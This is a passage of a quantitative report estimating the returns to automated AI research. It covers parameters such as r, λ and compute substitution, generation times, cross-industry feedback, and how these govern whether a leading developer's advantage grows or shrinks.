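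Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Progress accelerates when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows when it needs more than twice as many. The value of r is about 1.7 in the accelerating example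 and about 0.6 in the slowing one.

The table shows how much λ matters when r stays the same.

| r | p at λ = 1 | Length of each doubling relative to the last | p at λ = 0.5 | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.79 |

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 1.4, the growth curve reaches infinity after five and a half months when λ = 1 and after ten and a half months when λ = 0.5.

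At λ = 1 the exponent p equals 2 − 1/r, which approaches 2 only as r goes to infinity. The p = 2 examples earlier in the report, including Solomonoff's, therefore describe research that never gets harder. If λ is at most 1 and ideas get harder to find, automated software research has a p below 2, and a lead widens more slowly than in those examples.

Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example with r = 0.7 in which software efficiency first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, and progress keeps slowing after that.

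### What the past data show

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research input. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27 for the economy as a whole. A more careful statistical fit by Erdil and colleagues gives about 0.25.

The same data are almost no help in estimating λ and β separately, because input and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. The 67 years of observations provide only about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity.

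Chess provides much better data. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers publish each version's gain in playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, giving 255 measurements of efficiency. For research input, they counted the tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. They then looked for the values of λ and β that made the observed path most likely, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

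Their estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The range within two standard errors is roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so chess research may lie on either side of the threshold. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4. That shortcut assumes that both series have settled into steady exponential growth, and it can be badly wrong when λ is small.

Chess is also the only software field in the survey with usable separate estimates of the exponents, 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. They imply a p of 0.92, which is on the slow side of the threshold. If automated AI research behaved like this, each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the one before. After a thousandfold improvement, doublings would still take less than twice as long as at the start.

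For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over many years. They measured input as the number of people who had published papers in each field, according to the OpenAlex database. One growth rate cannot determine several unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Before they added any data, their 90 per cent range for r was 0.03 to 37.5.

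| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

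All four medians are above 1, and for computer vision and reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the probability is above 1. Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and its data are weak. Erdil and colleagues based the two-year doubling time on the usual figure for hardware and a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

The median estimates of λ in these fields run from 1.3 to 2.1. Taken literally, they mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, which is hard to believe when researchers so often duplicate work. The ratio r may still be about right, but without a reliable λ, the strength of any acceleration is unknown. For computer vision, an r of 1.44 gives a p of 1.31 if λ is 1, but only 1.12 if λ is as low as in chess.

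The measurements from these fields also don't match what the theory needs. The number of AI researchers that fit on a chip depends on how efficiently a finished model runs, but the computer vision figures describe training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning figures describe how much practice a system needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article about the same estimates, gives the most weight to chess because the chess data are best. It concludes that a value above 1 is very plausible for software, but that the evidence is not strong.

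### From past research to automated research

These fields don't include language models, which matter most. Eth and Davidson report that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI estimated r to be at least as high for language models as for computer vision. They start from roughly that level and adjust it in three steps.

Eth and Davidson first note that most measurements of software progress cover a model's basic training and ignore later improvements, such as extra training for particular tasks or programs that let the model use tools. These gains multiply the gains in training, and Eth and Davidson think they could raise r by up to a factor of two.

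Eth and Davidson next consider new abilities, since efficiency figures don't measure the improvement when a model can do something its predecessors couldn't do at all. They count such a gain as a doubling if it adds as much to the output of AI systems as a doubling of efficiency would, and guess that including these gains could raise r by another factor of two. Applying both adjustments in full to the r of 1.4 for computer vision would give 5.6. They settle on a range of about 1 to 4 for present-day research.

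Eth and Davidson's last adjustment instead lowers their range, to about 0.5 to 2, because they assume a fixed stock of chips. Past researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and develop methods that work only at a larger scale. According to Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find. This supports some reduction but doesn't establish its size.

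At λ = 1, this range runs from p = 0, where software would improve by the same absolute amount each year, to p = 1.5, where each doubling would take about 30 per cent less time than the last.

Each adjustment is a judgement rather than a measurement. The upward ones are also inconsistent if they include gains from later training and tool use in the output but leave the people who produced those gains out of the input. That workforce grew quickly from almost nothing, so counting it would lower r and cancel part of the adjustment.

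Eth and Davidson find support in other technologies. Across many kinds of algorithm, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of 4. They urge particular caution about this calculation. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for the type of chip used in AI, though both figures may be too high. High returns are therefore not unusual in computing, though chip designers also had growing budgets and better tools.

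### Problems with the measurements

The intervals around these estimates account for random variation but not for errors in what was counted. Counting researchers is especially difficult because ideas move between fields. For example, modern language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. These connections came from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out the people who invented them. Adding everyone in computer vision would include many people whose work has nothing to do with language.

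The choice of which research effort to count can move r across the threshold. Suppose software efficiency triples every year. If a narrow count of research effort also triples, r is 1. If a broader count that includes universities only doubles, r is 1.58. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field a narrow count tends to grow much faster than a broad one, because it starts from so few people.

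Paper counts have further weaknesses. Someone who contributed to a single paper counts as much as a full-time researcher, and an engineer who trains models at a company but never publishes doesn't count at all. The counts also leave out the computing power used for experiments. If companies publish less as competition increases, the counts will understate the growth of research and overstate r.

On the output side, a single average growth rate can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. Jones's equation has three unknown constants, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that separating them takes at least four measurements of efficiency if the measurements contain any noise. For most AI fields, researchers have had to assume that progress was steady. Reasoning models may have sped up progress since late 2024, but their gains are hard to express as a reduction in training compute.

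Another difficulty is that AI companies hired more people and bought more chips in the same years, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster machines let researchers try more complex ideas. Attributing gains from chips to people would make the estimated returns too high for a world with plenty of AI researchers and no new chips.

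Even good measurements of effort wouldn't prove that effort caused the progress, because researchers and funders are drawn to fields that are already advancing quickly. Economists usually handle this by looking for something that affects progress only by changing the effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in computer chess and did not find a usable one, so their estimate could be too high or too low.

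### Estimates from 2026

The most recent calculation is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). It assumes that software efficiency triples each year and that research effort, a combination of staff and computing power, does too. This puts r at exactly 1.

That result depends on which estimate of software progress one uses. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and the table below shows each one divided by two possible growth rates of research effort. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

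| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | What it covers | r if research effort triples each year | r if research effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.10 | 3.32 |

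If effort tripled, the range for r is 0.4 to 2.1, very close to Eth and Davidson's 0.5 to 2. With the newer figures, it is still not clear whether r is above or below 1. The largest disagreement is now about output, since the two estimates for all stages of training imply values of r that differ by almost a factor of two.

Effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside the company knows how large the share is. If the share averaged 5 per cent of research spending over those months, and software progress continued at its old pace, r would be about 0.7 instead of 1.

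Cunningham and colleagues also relax the assumption that AI systems do all the research. Let m be the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. With full automation and I = CA, m is 1. In general,

p = 1 + β(rm − 1)

so progress accelerates by itself only if r × m is above 1.

To estimate m, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 15 per cent for growth to accelerate without more staff or chips. Using reports from AI companies and their engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared, which makes m about 0.6. With m at 0.6, r would have to be above 1.7 for growth to accelerate.

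This suggests that AI research is not yet in the accelerating regime, but the margin is uncertain. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them range from 1.4-fold in one survey to fourfold at Anthropic, and an engineer who writes code four times faster doesn't necessarily make four times as many discoveries. The gain per point also appears to be rising, and could eventually push m above 1 if better software makes AI researchers more intelligent as well as more numerous. None of these estimates measures how many average researchers it would take to match one much better researcher.

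Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems. They are least certain about how AI capability affects the pace of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Watching the pace of progress wouldn't answer the question either. Burtsev shows that research can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without reinforcing itself.

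### Would the returns stay the same?

A forecast based on r also assumes that returns stay constant as AI systems take over the research. They can't stay constant forever, because r must fall to zero at the physical limits of efficiency. Eth and Davidson see no reason for those limits to lie just above the first systems able to automate AI research. They point out that training such systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, which leaves much room for improvement.

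Returns could fall earlier if AI systems are good at only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two necessary steps. If each step uses half of the total computing and AI systems make only one of them a hundred times more efficient, the whole process becomes less than twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

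Progress in software efficiency could also accelerate without a matching acceleration in AI's other abilities. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI systems that get better at research might improve algorithms without getting much better at law or management. A leader's advantage might then widen quickly in AI research but slowly in other fields.

Jones designed the equation for economies in which research input grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply that input many times over within months. With a constant λ of 0.4, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 250 times as fast, and adding more would speed it up without limit. But in practice some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time however many researchers there are.

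### Experiments that could narrow the range

Controlled experiments could avoid many of these problems. An AI company could randomly give some research teams more people and others more computing power, then compare how much each team improved the same training method. It could estimate λ by comparing the progress of large and small teams, and β by following teams of constant size as the method improved.

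Researchers could also test how much of the past progress came from better data by training old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data. They could check whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. The most informative experiments would need a training run as large as the leading companies' own, which few organisations can afford.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised trials of staff and computing power among the data they would like companies to produce. The closest substitute they cite estimated how well labour and computing power replace each other from changes in their relative prices, but its findings were inconclusive. They suggest making a trial cheaper by using AI systems in place of human staff. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,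 twice the computing power, or both. The answers would only be opinions, but they would bear directly on λ, which cannot be inferred from growth rates alone.

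## Do computing power, training time and other industries change the answer?

An r above 1 makes automated research accelerate only if researchers are the one thing in short supply. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and each new model takes time to train. If a company can't get more computing power or train models faster, progress may slow even when r is high. Other industries can have the opposite effect, because better chips and a richer economy could keep AI research accelerating even when r for software is below 1.

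### How a shortage of computing power caps research

Economists use a production function to describe how much a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is labour, whether human or AI. When σ is high, but not when it is low, extra researchers can make up for running fewer experiments, for instance by designing each one more carefully. γ is the share of research spending that goes to computing power, if we measure K and L relative to today's amounts and companies spend efficiently.

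If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed, only the computing term remains, and research effort can never exceed (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its present level. For example, if a laboratory has enough chips for ten experiments a week, a million AI researchers could choose those experiments extremely well, but they still couldn't run more than ten.

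The table shows how much research effort rises when computing power and labour each start with half of the spending.

| σ | Labour rises 10-fold | Labour rises 1,000-fold | Labour rises a million-fold | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

A thousandfold increase in labour is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies employ thousands. A thousandfold increase would double research effort at σ = 0.5 and multiply it by 266 at σ = 2.

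The cap also depends on γ, the share of research spending that goes to computing power. At σ = 0.8, the cap is 256 if that share is a quarter, but about 3 if it is three quarters. If researchers duplicate one another's work, progress speeds up by less than effort does. With λ = 0.5, a 16-fold rise in effort makes progress four times as fast.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for lasting acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when γ is a half. If σ is below 1, growth keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

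### What the cap does to a lead

Even with σ below 1, research can accelerate for a while. When AI systems do all the research, a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises effort by s per cent, where s is the labour term's share of the sum inside the production function. Growth speeds up while r × s is above 1, but s falls as AI labour becomes more abundant.

Suppose r is 1.5 and s starts at 0.8. Growth stops accelerating after a twofold improvement in software at σ = 0.5, a 16-fold improvement at σ = 0.8 and a 512-fold improvement at σ = 0.9. The ratio between two competitors with equal computing power would grow until roughly that point and then start to shrink. The time lag between them would stay the same throughout, because each competitor's speed still depends only on its own level.

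A cap also changes what extra chips are worth. Close to it, research effort is proportional to computing power and hardly depends on the number of AI researchers, so better software no longer brings in a more productive workforce. If the ratio of computing power stays fixed, the software ratio tends to

(C₁/C₂)^r

instead of (C₁/C₂)^(r/(1−r)). At r = 0.8, a competitor with twice the computing power ends up with software 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's, where the earlier formula gave 16. A 6.1-fold advantage, the most that ChinaTalk's estimate allows the United States over China, leads to a ratio of about 4 instead of about 1,400. The limit is finite above r = 1 too, and at r = 1.2 twice the computing power gives a ratio of 2.3.

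Amodei argued in 2025 that a temporary lead could become a durable one because AI systems will help build smarter AI systems. If σ is well below 1, that argument is much weaker for a leader with no more chips than its rivals.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way four AI developers had responded to prices. A company that wants the most research for its money should use more computing power per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. If it keeps its costs as low as possible, then

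ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage/price of computing power) + a constant

A company that responds to a 10 per cent rise in relative wages with about 20 per cent more computing power per employee has a σ of about 2.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Over the period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that computing power would not cap research.

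But the companies' best models also grew, and larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, whose input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its best models. This number is the computing power for research divided by that for training, multiplied by a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. A company that can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many.

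With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results conflict because the price of a unit of computing power fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

| Data or method | σ with computing power as the input | σ with full-size experiments as the input |
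|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test. That description fits the 0.89 estimate less well, because it lies on the other side of the threshold of 1, though with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could still be 1. If it were exactly 0.89 and spending were evenly split, the cap would be about 300 times present research effort, so a value below 1 doesn't mean that research would stall soon.

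The full-size-experiment estimate has a more serious problem. No developer publishes how much computing power it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every company in every year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the equation unsurprisingly accounts for 98 per cent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed a lot over time.

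Both estimates also cover companies whose staff grew gradually, so they provide little evidence about a thousandfold increase in researchers within a year or two, when the easiest ways to replace experiments with thought might run out.

AI systems might get around the shortage by becoming better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, a skill that Whitfill and Wu treat as fixed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed. Whether computing power limits research matters a great deal, because they calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if r were between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back. With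 σ at 0.5 and evenly split spending, research effort could at most double.

Training data could also hold research back. Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028 new internet data will probably arrive too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already avoid part of the problem by having models attempt tasks, checking which attempts succeed, and training them on the results. AI research suits this method because an AI system can test many changes quickly, whereas biology often needs slow and expensive laboratory work.

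### The time it takes to build a successor

In the growth equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a better training method helps only after someone has trained a model with it. Ord calls the time for one pass through this feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Suppose an AI system at level A helps to build a successor at level A + A², and each generation takes three months. If the growth is modelled as continuous, a system that starts at level 1 reaches infinity after three months, but with separate generations it has only reached level 2 by then.

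| Month | Level | Average doubling time over the last generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 | 1.9 months |
| 9 | 42 | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 1,806 | 17 days |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 8 days |

This growth is superexponential because the doubling time keeps falling. But the level is finite at every date, since only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true whenever the generation time has a minimum, no matter how fast the improvements grow.

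Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. If the generation time starts at three months and halves with every generation, infinitely many generations take only six months in total. The level then becomes infinite even if each generation adds just one unit. Generation times that fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum has no limit.

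He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI agent can already take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but this software is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, so the gains should soon run out. Designing a better basic training process takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

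Training runs for the best models can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an already trained model, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow an intelligence explosion.

Ord expects growth to pass through several phases if each generation improves the technology by a constant factor. Growth is exponential while humans do the research. It becomes superexponential as automation shortens the generation time, then exponential again, at a much faster rate, once the generation time stops falling. By the ratio rule, a lead would widen only during the superexponential phase and would keep its new ratio afterwards, until the technology approached its upper limit.

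### A follower less than one generation behind

Generation times also make leads appear and disappear. Suppose each generation takes three months and doubles the level, and the follower is one month behind. Each time the leader finishes a new model, it is ahead by a factor of two for one month. The follower then finishes its own model, and the two are equal for the next two months.

If automation cuts the generation time to a week for both, a one-month lag amounts to four or five generations, so the leader is always ahead by a factor of 16 or 32. The follower used to be level with the leader most of the time and now never is, even though its lag is still one month.

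If each generation took at least five weeks, the same follower would never be more than one generation behind. A short lag therefore becomes a large ratio only if the generation time falls below the lag. A company three weeks behind is at less risk from automated research if every useful improvement still needs a month of training.

A lead of one generation can still be large. In the table above, the model finished in month 15 is about 1,800 times better than the one before it, and a follower one month behind would be behind by that ratio for a month. The follower would also have to start its own training run on time, because waiting to study the leader's finished model would put it at least a full generation behind.

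### Acceleration through other industries

The corrections so far make acceleration look harder. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that looking at software alone can also make acceleration look harder than it is. In their model, progress and automation in one research field make research in others more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop between fields. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

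In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning superexponential, if the combined strength of the technological and economic loops exceeds the drag from diminishing returns. No single field has to meet this condition alone. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

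A much simpler case with two fields shows how such a small amount of automation can matter. Let AI labour be software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance. AI systems do all the software research, and each 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises the input to hardware research by a per cent, where a is the automated share. After research has adjusted, 1 per cent more AI labour yields r(software) per cent more software efficiency and a × r(hardware) per cent more hardware performance. Both add to AI labour, so growth accelerates if

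r(software) + a × r(hardware) > 1

At an r of 0.8, software research alone would slow down. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 5 for AI chips, though that may be too high. With 5 per cent automation, chips would add 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, bringing the total to 1.05, just above the threshold.

Acceleration can be slow even past the threshold. With λ = 1 in both fields, each doubling of AI labour would eventually take only about 0.6 per cent less time than the one before. Raising automation in hardware research to 20 per cent would increase that reduction to 9 per cent. The time to a singularity therefore depends heavily on the rest of the calibration. Chan and colleagues take the network result to show only that an explosion is possible in principle, because nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

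The effect of better hardware on a lead depends on who gets it. Suppose two companies buy the same chips in equal numbers and do their own software research at r = 0.8. New chips multiply both companies' growth rates by the same amount, so they don't change the ratio between them. But ideas still get harder to find, which slows the leader more than the follower. If λ is 1, a company that starts 10 per cent ahead is less than 1 per cent ahead after a ten-thousandfold improvement in software, even if growth accelerates throughout.

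If two countries kept their chips to themselves, each would have its own loop between software and hardware, and the country ahead in both would pull away once the sum passed 1. Acceleration through several industries is therefore more likely to widen a lead between closed economies than between companies with the same suppliers. It would probably also take longer, because chip factories take years to build, and that would give followers more time to copy.

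### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r must exceed 1.7 for progress to accelerate by itself at the present level of automation. Chan and colleagues draw on this work and conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that developers publish themselves. Most of the figures describe how much work AI systems do, which is hard to convert into a speed-up.

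| Measure | Reported figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code that its AI systems wrote | Over 90 per cent in November 2026 | Already close to its maximum, and counts all code equally |
| Anthropic's research work in which AI at least does large parts under close human direction | Over 90 per cent | Includes work in which people still make the decisions |
| Anthropic's research work that AI "leads" | 26 per cent in August 2026 | People still supervise, correct and approve the work |
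| Days of AI agents' work for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | 5.7 in November 2026 | Counts time spent, not results |

METR has come closest to measuring results. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems had probably contributed. AI training works best on well-specified tasks, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because the published assessment omits most of the decisive evidence.

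Even a true doubling of the pace would not show that research had become self-reinforcing, because a one-off improvement in tools could also cause it.

People also remain a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that sessions with its AI system Claude spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Infinitely fast AI would cut the length of a single session by only a fifth, while removing the wait would make it five times as fast. That fivefold speedup exaggerates the possible gain for the company, since one person can run several sessions at once and a waiting session needn't tie up a chip.

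AI systems still do some of the remaining human work badly. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. But some of the delay comes from human review and approval, which a company could drop at any time. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people already review less than 0.01 per cent of AI agents' activity at Anthropic and OpenAI, although they still set the main research directions and approve the most consequential decisions. Each step that a company automates makes the remaining human steps a larger share of the total time, so keeping them becomes a greater disadvantage in a race. A follower could gain on a more cautious leader by asking its staff to check less.

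Better data could settle some of these questions. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would help estimate the returns to research. Ord suggests that leading developers also report their generation times, separately for basic training and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

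## How large does the lead become under different estimates?

Published estimates of the returns to research fall both above and below 1, so they don't settle whether automated research would widen a lead or narrow it. If the competitors are equal and isolated, L^(1−p) − F^(1−p) stays constant, and we can use it to calculate how much the lead would change without knowing dates or speeds.

If p = 2 and the follower starts at level 1 and the leader at 1.2, the difference between the reciprocals of their levels stays at 0.167. So when the leader reaches 1,000, the follower is at about 6, and the leader's level is 168 times the follower's. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents, for more progress, and for a leader who starts at three times the follower's level.

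| Growth exponent p | Ratio starts at 1.2, leader reaches 1,000 | Ratio starts at 1.2, leader reaches a million | Ratio starts at 1.2, leader reaches a trillion | Ratio starts at 3, leader reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.02 | 1.003 | 1.00005 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 7,800 | 7.6 billion | 206 |
| 2 | 168 | 167,000 | 167 billion | 668 |

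The lead shrinks when p is below 1 and grows when p is above 1, but its final size differs little between values just either side of 1. If the leader starts 20 per cent ahead and reaches 1,000, raising p from 0.95 to 1.05 increases the final ratio from 1.14 to 1.29, while raising it from 1.05 to 1.5 increases the ratio to 14. The room for progress matters just as much. At p = 1.1, the same 20 per cent lead grows to 42 per cent after a thousandfold improvement and to a factor of 12 after a trillionfold one.

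While a lead is small, its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the growth rate, which doubles every 1/(p−1) doublings of the level. Doubling the growth rate takes twenty doublings of the level, or a millionfold improvement, at p = 1.05. It takes ten at p = 1.1, two at p = 1.5 and one at p = 2.

### From the returns to research to the size of a lead

Placing a published r in this table also requires β, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). Tadepalli (2026) derives the same relation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and explains why β is harder to find than r. A technology level has no natural unit, so data on research and progress can determine r without determining β. Measuring the level in AI researchers per chip supplies a unit, but finding β still requires λ, which is also poorly measured.

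The next table therefore uses two values of β. The lower, 0.25, is the median in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The higher, 0.5, is close to the 0.48 that Erdil and colleagues found for computer chess. The other values of r come from Tadepalli, from Cunningham and colleagues, and from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). All ratios are for a leader who starts 20 per cent ahead and reaches 1,000 times the follower's starting level.

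| Estimate | r | p at β = 0.25 | Final ratio | p at β = 0.5 | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, allowing for scarce computing power | About 0.3 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Davidson and Houlden, low end | 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Tadepalli, low end | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Tadepalli, central | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
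| Davidson and Houlden, median | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill, highest of three fields | 1.9 | 1.23 | 2.2 | 1.45 | 9.6 |
| Tadepalli, high end | 2.52 | 1.38 | 5.6 | Needs λ above 1 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden, high end | 3.6 | 1.65 | 40 | Needs λ above 1 | – |

For r up to 1.2, the 20 per cent lead never grows beyond 42 per cent. Large leads appear only towards the top of the published ranges, where the result depends heavily on the unknown β. At r = 1.9, doubling β raises the final ratio from 2.2 to 9.6. At r = 3.6, the ratio is 40 if β stays at 0.25, but only 2.1 if λ stays at 0.3, because p is then only 1.22.

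Ho and Whitfill appear twice because their answer depends on how they treat computing power. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which cover three fields of AI research and do not account for any shortage of chips. In a separate calculation for AI laboratories, Ho and Whitfill attribute about two thirds of research output to computing power and one third to researchers. If the number of researchers grows but computing power does not, the effective return falls to about a third, well below 1. If this correction is right, leads should shrink.

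Tadepalli's estimate comes from a different model of research. In the usual equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant researcher, which he finds implausible for AI. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. With efficiency gains alone, progress eventually stalls on the tasks that only people can do, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether growth accelerates, and it is the r to use in the formula for p.

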